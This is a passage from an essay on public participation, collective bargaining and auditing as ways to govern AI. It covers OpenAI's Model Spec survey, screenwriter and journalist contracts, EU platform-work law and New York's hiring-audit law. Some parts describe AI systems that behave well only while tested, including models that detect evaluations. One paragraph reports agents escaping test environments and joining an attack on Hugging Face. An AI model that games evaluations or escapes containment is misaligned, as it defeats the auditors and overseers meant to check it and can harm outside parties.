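This time the company recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. All could read English. Participants did not read the Spec. Each ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained the rankings. A separate AI model ranked the same responses according to the Spec, and on average participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most often over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy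 theories.

The 80% figure may overstate how much people agree with the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preference data probably influenced the ranking model. Where the Spec is vague, the model may have relied on what people tend to like, and so agreed with the participants for reasons unrelated to the Spec.

OpenAI used the disagreements to draft changes in two ways. An AI model looked for patterns, proposed new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer to the participants'. A researcher also read the responses and wrote proposals by hand. The researcher noticed some things the automated method missed, including that participants would value attention to indirect signs of suicidal intent, but could not work through as many responses.

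The proposals then went to internal reviewers, who adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news report, OpenAI changed its guidance on political content for broad audiences but did not adopt proposals on tailored political content or erotica for adults. OpenAI explained that participants judged one response at a time. Someone who sees a persuasive political message may find it harmless, without considering the effect of a campaign that generates a million of them, each adapted to its reader.

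This is a reasonable objection to relying on isolated rankings, and it concerns the kind of externality that Rahwan wants society to negotiate. But the company could have explained the risk to the participants and asked them again. It did not check any of the final proposals with them, and lists this as a limitation of the study. It also says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules that rank higher in the Spec's order of authority, so public input has the least influence on the rules that users and developers cannot override.

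OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) credits public feedback with many changes since the first version. It lists feedback forms, public criticism and efforts to gather "democratic inputs" together, without saying how much each contributed. Anyone at the company can propose a change, but final approval comes from "cross-functional stakeholders", who appear to be internal teams such as research, product and legal. The people its models affect can comment but cannot vote on changes.

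Changing the Spec also does not immediately change how a model behaves. OpenAI says the document usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models, and that training may lag behind or teach a model something else by mistake. It has released tests for compliance with the Spec and reports that newer models do better on them. These results suggest that the written rules matter, but they do not show how much the survey changed the answers users receive. The experiment with two constitutions is better evidence of whether stakeholder input changes behaviour, although it used models several generations older than those of 2026.

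### From consultation to control

The Democracy Levels framework, as Bachmann and colleagues summarise it, ranks public involvement in AI from minimal consultation to substantive collective control. Lee and colleagues similarly distinguish indirect participation, in which designers hear people's views and then decide, from direct participation, in which those views go straight into the algorithm. How close a project comes to collective control also depends on who can reject the outcome.

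| Project | How people's views reached the system | Who could refuse the result |
|---|---|---|
| WeBuildAI | Each participant's model voted on every donation | The dispatcher, for a single donation; the charity, for the whole algorithm |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Researchers edited the statements with the broadest support and trained a model on them | Anthropic, which remained free to use its own constitution in its products |
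| OpenAI's 2025 survey | A researcher and an AI model turned rankings into proposed rules | The company's internal reviewers |

OpenAI's survey was close to pure consultation. The public constitution went further because it determined how researchers trained a model, but only in an experiment. *WeBuildAI* came closest to collective control because nobody edited the participants' models before those models voted. None of the three let participants force the organisation to accept an outcome it disliked.

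The stakeholders of 412 Food Rescue had some power because the charity cannot operate unless donors offer food, volunteers deliver it and organisations accept it. Any of them can stop, so the charity has a practical reason to take their votes seriously. Someone who spends an hour ranking chatbot responses has much less leverage, and the clients of a food pantry have even less.

Critics use the term "participation-washing" for inviting people to take part mainly to make a decision look legitimate. This is easy to hide because "participation" can mean so many things. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), a survey of the field, finds that current practice "lacks a shared ethos or set of principles". Some writers even use the term "co-designers" for people whose reviews, location data and answers to online puzzles train AI systems. Bachmann and colleagues agree with critics that these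 people typically receive no recognition, pay or meaningful influence.

The term "society-in-the-loop" has broadened in the same way. In *Beyond the Interface*, Mafi, Maleki and colleagues (2026) apply it to a video surveillance system that alerts users to unusual behaviour. They drew on interviews and focus groups, and the groups they list are security staff, local business owners and police, but not the people on camera. Users can mark an alert as right or wrong, and the system learns from their answers. In Rahwan's terms this is a human in the loop, because the people under surveillance have not agreed to anything.

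The charge of only wanting to look democratic is only partly fair to OpenAI's survey. The company published the data, admitted that it had rejected some proposals and conceded that a largely automated process may not provide enough legitimacy. It would have had little reason to draw attention to these points if it cared only about appearances. But its announcement led with the finding that people "largely agree" with its Model Spec, and that finding depends on the judgment of OpenAI's own ranking model.

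Defenders of non-binding participation can also point to what organizations have learned from it. The charity's staff learned that they had misjudged their volunteers, and OpenAI found passages in its Spec that needed clearer wording. Huang and colleagues released their data and code, so other researchers can choose a different cut-off and see which principles remain. Their results also weaken one argument for ignoring the public, since the model trained on the public's principles was about as capable as the other model.

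These benefits still depend on an organisation wanting to act on what it hears. People who were not invited to take part sometimes have more effect. Lee and colleagues describe how officials in Boston commissioned software to set school starting times in a way that would reduce racial disparities. The developers overlooked other things that mattered to the people affected, who had no seat in the design process and no model voting on their behalf. Those people objected so strongly that the city never adopted the schedule, which also meant losing whatever reduction in racial disparities it would have achieved.

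## What binding negotiated agreements have achieved

The people who objected to Boston's school schedule stopped it, but they had no agreement that would bind the city the next time it commissioned software. Some workers are covered by a collective agreement, which is a contract between a union and one or more employers. If the union thinks an employer has broken it, the union can usually take the dispute to an arbitrator, a private judge whose ruling both sides have agreed in advance to accept. American screenwriters and journalists have used these contracts to limit what their employers do with AI. The European Union is trying to give couriers and drivers who work through apps some similar protection by law.

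### The screenwriters' contract

The Writers Guild of America, a pair of sister unions for film and television writers, went on strike on 2 May 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It was negotiating with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which represents the studios. Much of the dispute was about pay, but the Guild also wanted rules on AI. Fortune (2023) reported that the studios said it was too early for such rules and preferred to wait until 2026. The studios agreed to terms that September, after a strike that the law firm DLA Piper (2023) puts at 148 days.

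The union's eastern branch lists the main terms in Writers Guild of America East's *Artificial Intelligence*:

- Text generated by AI does not count as "literary material", the contract's term for what a writer writes.
- If a studio gives a writer an unpublished AI-generated draft to work on, it must pay and credit her as the first writer of the script.
- The studio must tell a writer if any material it gives her contains AI-generated text.
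- A writer may use AI if the studio consents, but the studio may not require her to.
- The studios must meet the Guild to discuss how they use AI and how they intend to use it.

The rule about drafts is the one most likely to affect a studio's decisions. Suppose a studio pays $100,000 for a first draft and $40,000 for a rewrite. Without the rule, it could generate the first draft and pay a writer $40,000 to rewrite it, saving $60,000 even though she might do nearly as much work as she would on a first draft. Under the contract she gets the $100,000, so generating the draft doesn't reduce her fee.

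Credits matter for a similar reason, because they affect a writer's residuals, which are payments for the continued use of her work. According to the Writers Guild of America, a television writer under the 2023 contract whose episode was based on source material, such as a novel, received about two-thirds of the fixed residual for a script that was entirely her own. The AI terms prevent a studio from cutting her payment by about a third by counting a page of AI-generated plot as source material.

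The contract does not forbid studios to generate scripts, but it ensures that they save no money by having a writer fix one. This protects writers as long as studios need them. If a program could produce a script that a studio was willing to film unchanged, the studio would not have to pay a writer.

There is little evidence that the terms have changed what studios do. Before the 2026 negotiations, the Guild's magazine, Written By, reported that the Guild had met separately with every major studio and had seen no evidence that they were using AI to generate written material or assigning writers to work on it. The contract may be the reason, but studios might also have held back because AI-generated scripts were poor or because they were unsure who would own them. A studio could also have secretly broken the disclosure rule without leaving evidence, unless a writer became suspicious and told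 the Guild.

The terms also leave out much of what worried writers. Studios own the scripts they pay for, and Fortune noted that the contract did not prohibit them from training AI systems on those scripts. The Guild only reserved the right to argue that such training breaks the contract or the law. The contract also could not bind AI developers, who were not part of the negotiations. The Guild believes that developers have already trained their models on its members' work without permission, but the right to sue for copyright infringement generally belongs to the studios. In December 2024 the Guild wrote to the heads of seven studios, urging them to act.

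Viewers had no part in the negotiations either. Some may care whether a person wrote what they watch, but the listed terms require the studio to make disclosures to the writer, not the audience.

### A duty to give notice

When the contract came up for renewal in 2026, the two sides reached a tentative deal after less than a month (Ulaby, 2026, *Hollywood studios reach a tentative agreement with writers union*). The new contract keeps all the AI terms from 2023 and adds one about training. The Writers Guild of America's *Memorandum of Agreement for the 2026 WGA Theatrical and Television Basic Agreement* (2026) requires a studio to notify the Guild in writing if it licenses writers' work to train an AI system and the licence meets several conditions.

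| What happens to the scripts | Must the studio notify the Guild under this term? |
|---|---|
| The studio sells an outside company a licence to train a commercial chatbot that the public can use to write new scripts | Yes |
| It gives the same company the same licence for nothing | No, because the studio receives no compensation |
| It sells the licence to a company in its own corporate group | No, because the term covers only unaffiliated companies |
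| It pays an outside company to build a tool that only the studio will use | No, because the tool is not available to the public |
| A developer trains on the scripts without asking | No, because the studio has granted no licence |

Once the Guild has received notice, it can ask for a meeting to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any". A studio could therefore sell a licence, inform the Guild and attend the meeting, and comply fully with the contract without sharing any of the money. The Guild can still find out which studios are selling licences and use what it learns in its next negotiation, although it may have to keep the details confidential.

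That will not be soon, because the new contract lasts until 1 May 2030, whereas the 2023 contract ran for less than three years. The Writers Guild of America says it accepted the longer term to get the money it needed for its members' health fund, a main aim of the negotiations. It expects the fund to receive at least $321 million more over the life of the contract, including $280 million in new money from the companies. People outside the negotiations cannot know whether the Guild could have won a share of licence fees by asking for less for the fund. But a union has to use the same bargaining power for everything its members want, and a sick writer may reasonably care more about her insurance than about a training licence that her studio might never sell.

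Actors and directors also negotiated AI terms in 2026. Jackson Lewis, a law firm that represents employers, compares the three agreements in *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, concentrated on digital replicas, which are computer-generated copies of a real performer's face or voice. Its agreement has detailed rules on when a producer needs the performer's consent, what the performer earns, and how the producer must keep the replica secure. A producer who wants to use a wholly synthetic performer in a human role that a person would otherwise have played must bargain with the union. The Directors Guild strengthened directors' creative authority over AI-generated footage and obtained an employer-funded training programme.

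The actors' rules on consent go further than the writers' right to a meeting. Ownership probably explains part of the difference. A studio needs an actor's permission for many uses of her face even without a union, whereas the writers were asking for a say over scripts the studios already owned.

### Two AI tools at Politico

In 2024 the journalists of Politico and its sister publication E&E News ratified their first union contract. Their union, the PEN Guild, had pushed for protection against job losses and lower standards caused by AI. Under the contract, Politico had to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that would materially affect journalists' duties or could lead to layoffs. Any AI used in newsgathering also had to meet Politico's own ethical standards and include human oversight.

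Politico then launched two AI products without giving notice. One, Live Summaries, covered the Democratic National Convention and the vice-presidential debate in 2024. The other, Report-Builder, wrote 500-word policy reports for paying subscribers and cited the work of named journalists. According to *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), by the parent union NewsGuild, the arbitrator found that Politico had placed the summaries prominently on its homepage without having anyone edit them, and left factual errors uncorrected. The reports also contained "glaring errors", and no editor reviewed them.

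The journalists filed grievances in August 2024, and the arbitrator ruled on 26 November 2025 that Politico had broken the contract. The two sides negotiated a remedy over the following months. According to NewsGuild's *VICTORY*, Politico agreed to shut down Report-Builder and not to bring back Live Summaries.

This is much clearer evidence of an effect than the screenwriters' contract has produced so far. A company withdrew AI products because its workers enforced an agreement. The people who ranked chatbot answers for OpenAI could not have done that. The details of the ruling come from the union, which won the case. *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'* (Ponsford, 2025), a trade-press report, also attributes its account of the findings to the union. But the union would have had little to gain from falsely announcing that a product had closed, because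 subscribers could have seen that it was still running.

The case also shows how an agreement can put a human in the loop. Politico already had editors, a style guide and a system for publishing articles, but managers had let the summaries bypass all of them. The contract gave the journalists two grounds for objecting when the company left the editors out. An arbitrator can decide from the dates whether Politico gave 60 days' notice. Deciding whether an AI summary meets ethical standards takes more judgment, but the contract referred to Politico's own standards, so the arbitrator could compare the tool's work with what the newsroom required of its staff.

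However, the ruling in the journalists' favor came about 15 months after the first grievances and more than a year after the election that the summaries had covered. It did not help readers who had relied on a false summary of the debate.

The arbitrator's decision was also limited in scope. It said that AI "as used in these instances" could not yet match the accuracy and reliability of human work, so a better tool used with more care might be acceptable. Politico could propose one next year, give 60 days' notice and bargain over it. Bargaining in good faith doesn't require either side to agree, so the notice clause gives the journalists time and a chance to be heard, but no automatic veto.

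Readers benefited from the contract, though they were not a party to it. Their interests happened to coincide with those of the journalists, whose reputations suffer if an AI report misrepresents an article with their name on it. The two groups might disagree about a tool that made no errors but did the work of 20 reporters. Many subscribers would welcome faster and cheaper reports, while the union would have good reason to resist. If the union blocked the tool, its members would keep their jobs, but subscribers would be left with slower and more expensive reports. A contract between two parties can harm a third, just as the carmaker and its passengers can benefit at the expense of pedestrians.

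### Couriers and the Platform Work Directive

An app-based courier usually has much less bargaining power than a screenwriter. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes how companies such as Uber and Deliveroo use algorithms to hire workers, assign their tasks, set their pay and fire them. A courier who complains can lose her income overnight if the company deactivates her account. Most such companies also treat their workers as self-employed, so they lack sick pay and other employee rights.

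The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, requires member states to pass laws under which courts and authorities presume that a platform worker is an employee if the facts show that the company directs and controls her work. The company then has to prove otherwise. Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that these facts include the use of automated monitoring and decision-making. Couriers can therefore show more easily that they are employees if the company manages them closely through an app.

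The directive also regulates the algorithms themselves. It combines review by an individual with consultation of the workers as a group.

| What the company wants to do | What the directive requires |
|---|---|
| Use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them | Inform the workers about the systems |
| Restrict, suspend or close a worker's account | Have a human make the decision |
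| Make another significant decision about a worker by algorithm | Let her have an explanation, a human review and a way to contest it |
| Introduce such a system or change it substantially | Inform and consult the workers' representatives first |
| Process data on workers' emotions or private conversations, or predict whether they will join a union | Nothing makes this lawful; the directive prohibits it |

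Punto Informatico's *Gig economy* sets out the rule on closing accounts, and Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) describes the duty to consult. Both protections are useful because they deal with different problems. Suppose an app flags for suspension any courier who declines more than a fifth of the orders it offers. If a courier's phone is broken and the app records ten unseen orders as refusals, a person who checks the log can find the mistake and keep her account open.

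Another courier declined a quarter of her orders because the roads were icy. Her record is accurate, so a reviewer who looks only for errors will find none and suspend her. To help her, the company would have to change the rule, perhaps by not counting refusals in bad weather. That change is a matter for the workers' representatives, who can also say whether the rule leads people to take orders they consider unsafe. Workers in several countries have told Human Rights Watch that bonuses, ratings and other algorithmic pressures led them to take such orders.

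Consultation gives these representatives less power than the screenwriters had in 2023. The company must explain the rule and listen, but the duty to consult does not in itself oblige it to accept their advice. Consultation also requires couriers to have representatives, and couriers find it harder to organise than journalists in one newsroom because they work alone and may ride for several apps at once. The ban on predicting who will join a union may help, since a company with such predictions could give likely organisers less work.

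Other people on the road have no representatives in this process. Human Rights Watch cites a 2026 study by the Technical University of Dresden in which delivery riders in Germany had nearly one traffic accident a year on average, and about five in their first year on the job. Some of these accidents may happen because riders are hurrying because of an app, and pedestrians can be hurt in them. Pedestrians have to rely on the protections riders seek for themselves to keep them safe too.

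### Four countries on time

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026). 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026) reports that about ten other states had finished consultations or published plans by then, and that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic already complied with parts of the directive. A few days before the deadline, Human Rights Watch had counted eight states, including Germany, that had not published a draft.

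The European Commission estimates that about 43 million people in the EU work through platforms. Most of them now have to wait for their parliaments to pass national laws. For example, the GDPR gives a German courier some protection if an algorithm alone makes a decision that significantly affects her, but German law does not yet require the company to consult her representatives before it changes the algorithm.

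Before the directive, Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employee status. Spain introduced a presumption of employment in 2021 and Belgium followed in 2023, according to Littler's *EU Platform Work Directive*. Researchers studying how such a presumption affects bargaining could start with these earlier laws, because the four countries that met the directive's deadline have had too little time to show results.

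The delay matters less if the late laws are good. Poland's draft, published in August 2026, goes further than the directive requires. Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026) explains that under the draft, labour inspectors could start a procedure to reclassify workers on their own initiative. A courier would then not have to risk her income by bringing the case herself. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) reports that Silvia Rainone, a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, sees a serious risk that the Czech government will use its new law as a "Trojan horse" to weaken labour protections in other sectors. But she does not consider the missed deadline itself especially serious, particularly in countries with recent or upcoming elections.

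The Commission can take a government that misses the deadline to the EU's Court of Justice, which can impose fines. In 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for delays over a separate directive on whistle-blowers. Such fines give governments a reason to act, but the money does not go to the couriers who went without protection during the delay.

Part of the uncertainty comes from how the EU reached agreement. The Commission proposed the directive in late 2021 with EU-wide criteria for who counts as an employee. Littler recounts that governments could not agree on the criteria and approved the directive at the third attempt, in March 2024, after leaving most of the detail to each member state. A courier's employment status can therefore still depend on which country she works in.

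### When an agreement has force

The screenwriters and the studios did something similar in 2023. They could not agree on whether studios may train AI on writers' scripts, so they left that question to the courts and signed a contract on the rest. This is often a sensible way to negotiate, since the writers were better off with a rule on rewrites than with no contract. But the resulting agreement may be weakest on the subject that divided the parties most. If passengers and pedestrians negotiated the settings of self-driving cars, they would probably agree quickly on brake inspections and put off the question of who bears the risk.

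Workers' gains depended heavily on their bargaining power. The screenwriters stopped supplying scripts, and after 148 days the studios accepted terms they had wanted to postpone for three years. Proposals such as *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation* would let all stakeholders take part in governance, but taking part gives less influence to people who have nothing to withhold. Couriers whom an app company only consults are in that position unless they can organise a strike or go to court.

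Agreements were also easier to enforce when outsiders could see a breach. Politico published its AI summaries on its homepage, so the journalists could find them without an inspector. A studio develops scripts in private, so the Guild depends largely on meetings, disclosures and what its members notice. A courier sees even less of the system that ranks her against other couriers, so she needs the right to information before she can use any other right. Once a breach is visible, it helps if it is also easy to prove. A requirement for "sixty days' notice" demands less than one for "responsible use of AI", but an employer that fails to give the notice will struggle to argue that it complied.

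Finally, the party that signed had to control the AI system. Politico could switch off its own tools. The studios could promise not to underpay writers for fixing AI drafts, but they could not promise that an AI company wouldn't use scripts it had copied from the internet. A carmaker controls its fleet's software, so pedestrians would be negotiating with the right company. Pedestrians would still have little to withhold from the carmaker. But a legislature can give a weak group rights before negotiations begin, as the Platform Work Directive does for couriers.

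## Can an agreement be monitored, enforced and revised in time?

If a carmaker signs an agreement with pedestrians, the pedestrians cannot easily tell whether it complies. Politico's journalists could read the faulty AI summaries on the homepage, but a pedestrian who sees one car brake late does not know whether the whole fleet does. Someone has to measure how the cars behave, act if the carmaker breaks the terms, and renegotiate the terms when circumstances change.

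### Why auditors test behaviour

Reading the software can show whether it follows rules that programmers wrote by hand, such as one that bars loans to children. But Rahwan points out that discrimination often comes from the interaction between an algorithm and its data. Two companies could train hiring models with identical code, one on the records of an employer that promoted women and the other on the records of an employer that did not. The models might treat women very differently, and nobody could discover this by comparing the code. Rahwan adds that societies regulate people by observing what they do and judging it against a standard, not by inspecting their neural circuits.

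Journalists can do some of this without a company's permission. Rahwan cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that web searches for names common among African Americans brought up advertisements suggesting an arrest record. Reporters have also found websites that charged different users different prices. Such tests are independent, but they cover only what an outsider can see. A reporter can search for names, for example, but cannot find out which applicants a company's hiring model rejected.

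A professional auditor can learn more if the company provides access. She might send a hiring model pairs of applications that differ only in an irrelevant detail, or test a car's software in simulated traffic to see whether it protects passengers at the expense of cyclists.

Audits happen at intervals, so Rahwan also wants continuous measurement, some of it by other programs. Amitai and Oren Etzioni have proposed "oversight programs" that monitor and audit AI systems in operation. One such program could calculate the bias of a news filter in real time and raise an alarm when it passes a limit. Another could examine every braking decision in a fleet of vehicles, which no human could do. But such a program measures only what its designers thought of measuring, and someone still has to respond to the alarm. If its developers trained it on the same data as the system it monitors, it may also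 make the same mistakes.

### Auditing one clause

The parties to an agreement on a hiring model might write that "no group may bear a disproportionate risk of rejection". An auditor cannot test this until the parties also choose a metric, a threshold, a sample and a consequence.

| What the parties must choose | Their choice in this example |
|---|---|
| Metric | The share of each group that the model advances, divided by the share for the most successful group |
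| Threshold | At least 0.8 |
| Sample | Last year's 2,000 male and 2,000 female applicants |
| Consequence | If the model fails, the company stops using it until a new version passes |

New York City uses this metric, the *impact ratio*, in its audits of hiring tools. The threshold comes from the "four-fifths rule", which American federal agencies have used to spot possible discrimination. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is a rule of thumb, not the legal standard.

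If the model advances 1,000 of the men and 840 of the women, the rates are 50% and 42%. The impact ratio is 0.42 / 0.50 = 0.84, so the model passes. But 400 of the women might have taken a career break, perhaps to look after a child.

| Female applicants | Number | Advanced | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No career break | 1,600 | 800 | 50% |
| Career break | 400 | 40 | 10% |

Women without a career break do as well as men, but 90% of women with one do not advance. The auditor misses this because nobody told them to treat people with career breaks as a group. New York's law also leaves out some groups, since it requires comparisons by sex, race and ethnicity, but not by age, disability or pregnancy.

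Missing information can also change the result. Let *n* be the number of women who applied, *s* the number the model advanced, and *x* the number of further applicants whose sex the company does not know. Gerchick and colleagues calculate the range in which the women's true rate must lie:

*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ true rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*).

With 500 unknown applicants, the women's rate could be anywhere from 33.6%, if all of them were women whom the model rejected, to 53.6%, if all were women whom it advanced. If the men's rate stays at 50%, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's could be as low as 0.67. In the worst case, as few as 101 unknown applicants would bring it below 0.8.

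The ratio is also unreliable for small groups. If a model gives every applicant a 50% chance and only 50 men and 50 women apply, luck alone will push the ratio below 0.8 about one time in four. With 2,000 of each, this would almost never happen. New York therefore lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In a sample of 4,000, they could leave out a group of 79 people even if the model rejected all of them.

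The metric must also match how the company uses the tool. For tools that score applicants, New York's auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 2,000 men and 2,000 women apply, and 1,020 of the men and 980 of the women score above the median. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.96. But if the company interviews only the top 400, and 300 of these are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.33.

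A model can have a good ratio and still choose badly. A company that picked its interviewees at random would score close to 1 but would reject many of the best applicants.

### Passing the test and failing on the road

A system may behave well only while it is being tested. Rahwan compares this to the "defeat devices" that Volkswagen put in its diesel cars, software that let the cars pass formal emissions tests but weakened their emissions controls on the road. A self-driving car might detect that it was in a simulator, for instance because it met far more life-and-death dilemmas than it would on real streets, and drive more carefully there. Recent AI models sometimes detect that they are being tested.

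Rahwan proposes auditing a system in real conditions even after it has passed its first test. The auditor can then compare the two sets of results. If the cars leave cyclists 1.5 metres in the simulator but 1.1 metres on the street, she knows the simulator results are unreliable, even if she cannot tell whether the cause is a trick or a poor simulation.

An employer or auditor can also defeat a test by choosing unsuitable data. New York allows auditors to use invented "test data" if an employer has too few real records. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which a standard programming function had given fictional applicants random scores, which come out roughly equal for every group, whatever the real tool does. Even with real records, auditors have considerable freedom. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the law does not stop them from leaving out some periods,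 as long as they disclose it, and that the rules do not settle how they should get access to the algorithm or interpret the evidence.

### New York's hiring law

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). The city enacted Local Law 144 in 2021 and began to enforce it in July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools to choose among candidates must commission an independent audit every year, publish a summary and notify the candidates.

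In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices. They spent up to half an hour on each site, as a determined job-seeker might. After checking what the students found and writing to the employers, the researchers had audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, only 14 had published an audit.

Nobody can tell how many of the employers without a published audit broke the law, a situation the study calls "null compliance". Such an employer might not use an automated hiring tool, might consider its tool exempt, or might be hiding a bad result. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same model and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes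 its hiring process. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Hiding an audit result may cost less than publishing it. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more. In a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. They also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below the four-fifths threshold, but only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits did.

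Gerchick and colleagues later spent hundreds of hours gathering 116 audits published up to November 2024. Of these, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. The contrast is smaller than it seems, because an audit contains many ratios and only one has to be low. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' sex or race was unknown. Under the worst-case assumption about these applicants, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If they resembled the other applicants in sex and race, the figure was still 28%.

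New York City did little to find out which employers had broken its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review published in December 2025 by the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, relied mainly on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. The department found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, whereas the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and having them demonstrate their tools where appropriate.

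Even with better enforcement, Local Law 144 would lack part of what an agreement needs. It has a metric and some rules about the sample, but no threshold, and under the department's guidance employers need not act on the results. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 every year and still comply fully.

Other laws may impose consequences for using a biased tool. The National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* describes a December 2025 amendment to New York State's human rights law, which now expressly allows claims against employment practices with a discriminatory effect, whatever the employer intended. The employer can defend a tool by showing that it is job-related, that the business needs it and that no less discriminatory practice would meet that need. In Illinois, using AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions has been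 a civil rights violation since January 2026, according to The National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Laws like these give employers a reason to fix biased tools, but they also make a published audit more useful to anyone suing an employer, which gives employers another reason to keep unfavorable audits private.

### Who can start an inquiry

The people a system affects may be the first to notice that something is wrong, so it matters whether they can get anyone to investigate. Under Local Law 144, they can complain to the city. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the city's official page on the law, invites people to report employers that use a tool without the required audit. But the law gives applicants no right to sue, and an applicant who received no notice may not know that a tool was used.

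The same department has since used a more promising method in another field. In September 2026, New York announced a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash over alleged breaches of the city's delivery worker laws. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), $115 million goes directly to more than 260,000 workers. DoorDash must also set up a monitoring system through which workers can send their trip details to the department's new data division, so that analysts can identify violations.

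This could solve a problem that a lone worker faces. A courier underpaid by $4 may suspect a mistake, but the sum is hardly worth a lawsuit. If 3,000 couriers each report losing $4 on the same kind of trip, the analysts have found a pattern. The settlement concerns pay and is too recent to show results, but rejected applicants could report to a hiring council in a similar way. They would first have to know that an employer had used the tool, so the duty to notify them would need better enforcement.

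In Europe, the Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine the provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The Commission's AI Office sent companies its first formal questions later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered safety, independent evaluations and monitoring after release, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate a model itself.

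On 6 November the European Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from their test environments. In one case, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying that companies had reported incidents as the AI Act requires. But the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. Companies cannot report incidents they have not noticed, so regulators also need reports from the people and businesses affected.

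A different EU rule gives such people a clearer role. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate sexually explicit or intimate images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that individuals and organisations can complain to the authorities or go directly to court, and that the AI Office has a complaint tool for the systems it supervises.

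| Arrangement | What an affected person can do | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| New York's hiring law | Complain to the city | A fine of up to $1,500 per violation per day |
| New York's DoorDash settlement | Send trip details to the city's analysts | The city identifies further violations |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Alert the press or the AI Office, which decides whether to ask questions | An evaluation, restricted access or a fine of up to 3% of turnover |
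| EU ban on intimate images without consent | Complain, or go to court | A fine of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover |

A company may also invite outside evaluators. They could see more than a regulator that relies on written answers, especially if they work inside the company and can observe a system before its release. But people harmed by the system would have no right to call them in, and the company could ask them to leave unless it had made a binding commitment to give them access.

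### Slow agreements and fast software

Critics of negotiated agreements can point out that AI systems change faster than the terms that govern them. New York's hiring law began as a bill in early 2020. The city began enforcing it more than three years later, and the Comptroller's review came out more than two years after that. By contrast, a carmaker could update its fleet's software every few weeks.

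*The Last Vote* (Sahoo and Chhawacharia, 2025) proposes committees representing different stakeholders that would assess risky uses of language models and could order design changes, restrictions or a shutdown. The committees would revise their risk thresholds every year. But the roadmap takes six years to reach its final phase, and the committees would get their enforcement powers only in the second phase, two to four years after the start. Sahoo and Chhawacharia have not tested the proposal, and they acknowledge that it offers only limited means of making powerful companies comply.

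Rahwan expects the delay between diagnosing a problem and adjusting policy to shrink as data science improves. The delay also matters less than it first appears, because people's values do not change with every software update. If pedestrians and passengers agree on setting B, under which 28 of each die every year, that limit can still apply after 20 new versions of the software. A clause that fixed the braking distance for one version could be out of date within a month. It therefore makes sense for the agreement to limit a system's effects and leave the engineering to the company.

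The auditor then needs a fast way to check the limits, and counting deaths is too slow. Suppose an update shifts the cars from setting B to setting A, which raises pedestrian deaths from 28 to 40 a year. In the first three months, she would expect 10 deaths instead of 7, a difference that could easily be chance. Even after a full year, if she raised the alarm at 38 or more deaths, she would miss the change about one time in three. In years when nothing had changed, she would raise a false alarm about one time in 25.

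The auditor could count near misses instead. If these are 100 times as common as deaths and rise in proportion, she would expect about 77 a week after the update rather than 54, and could detect the change within a week or two. But near misses are only a substitute for what the parties care about. A car might learn to avoid whatever she counts as a near miss without becoming any safer, so she would still need to check the count against actual injuries.

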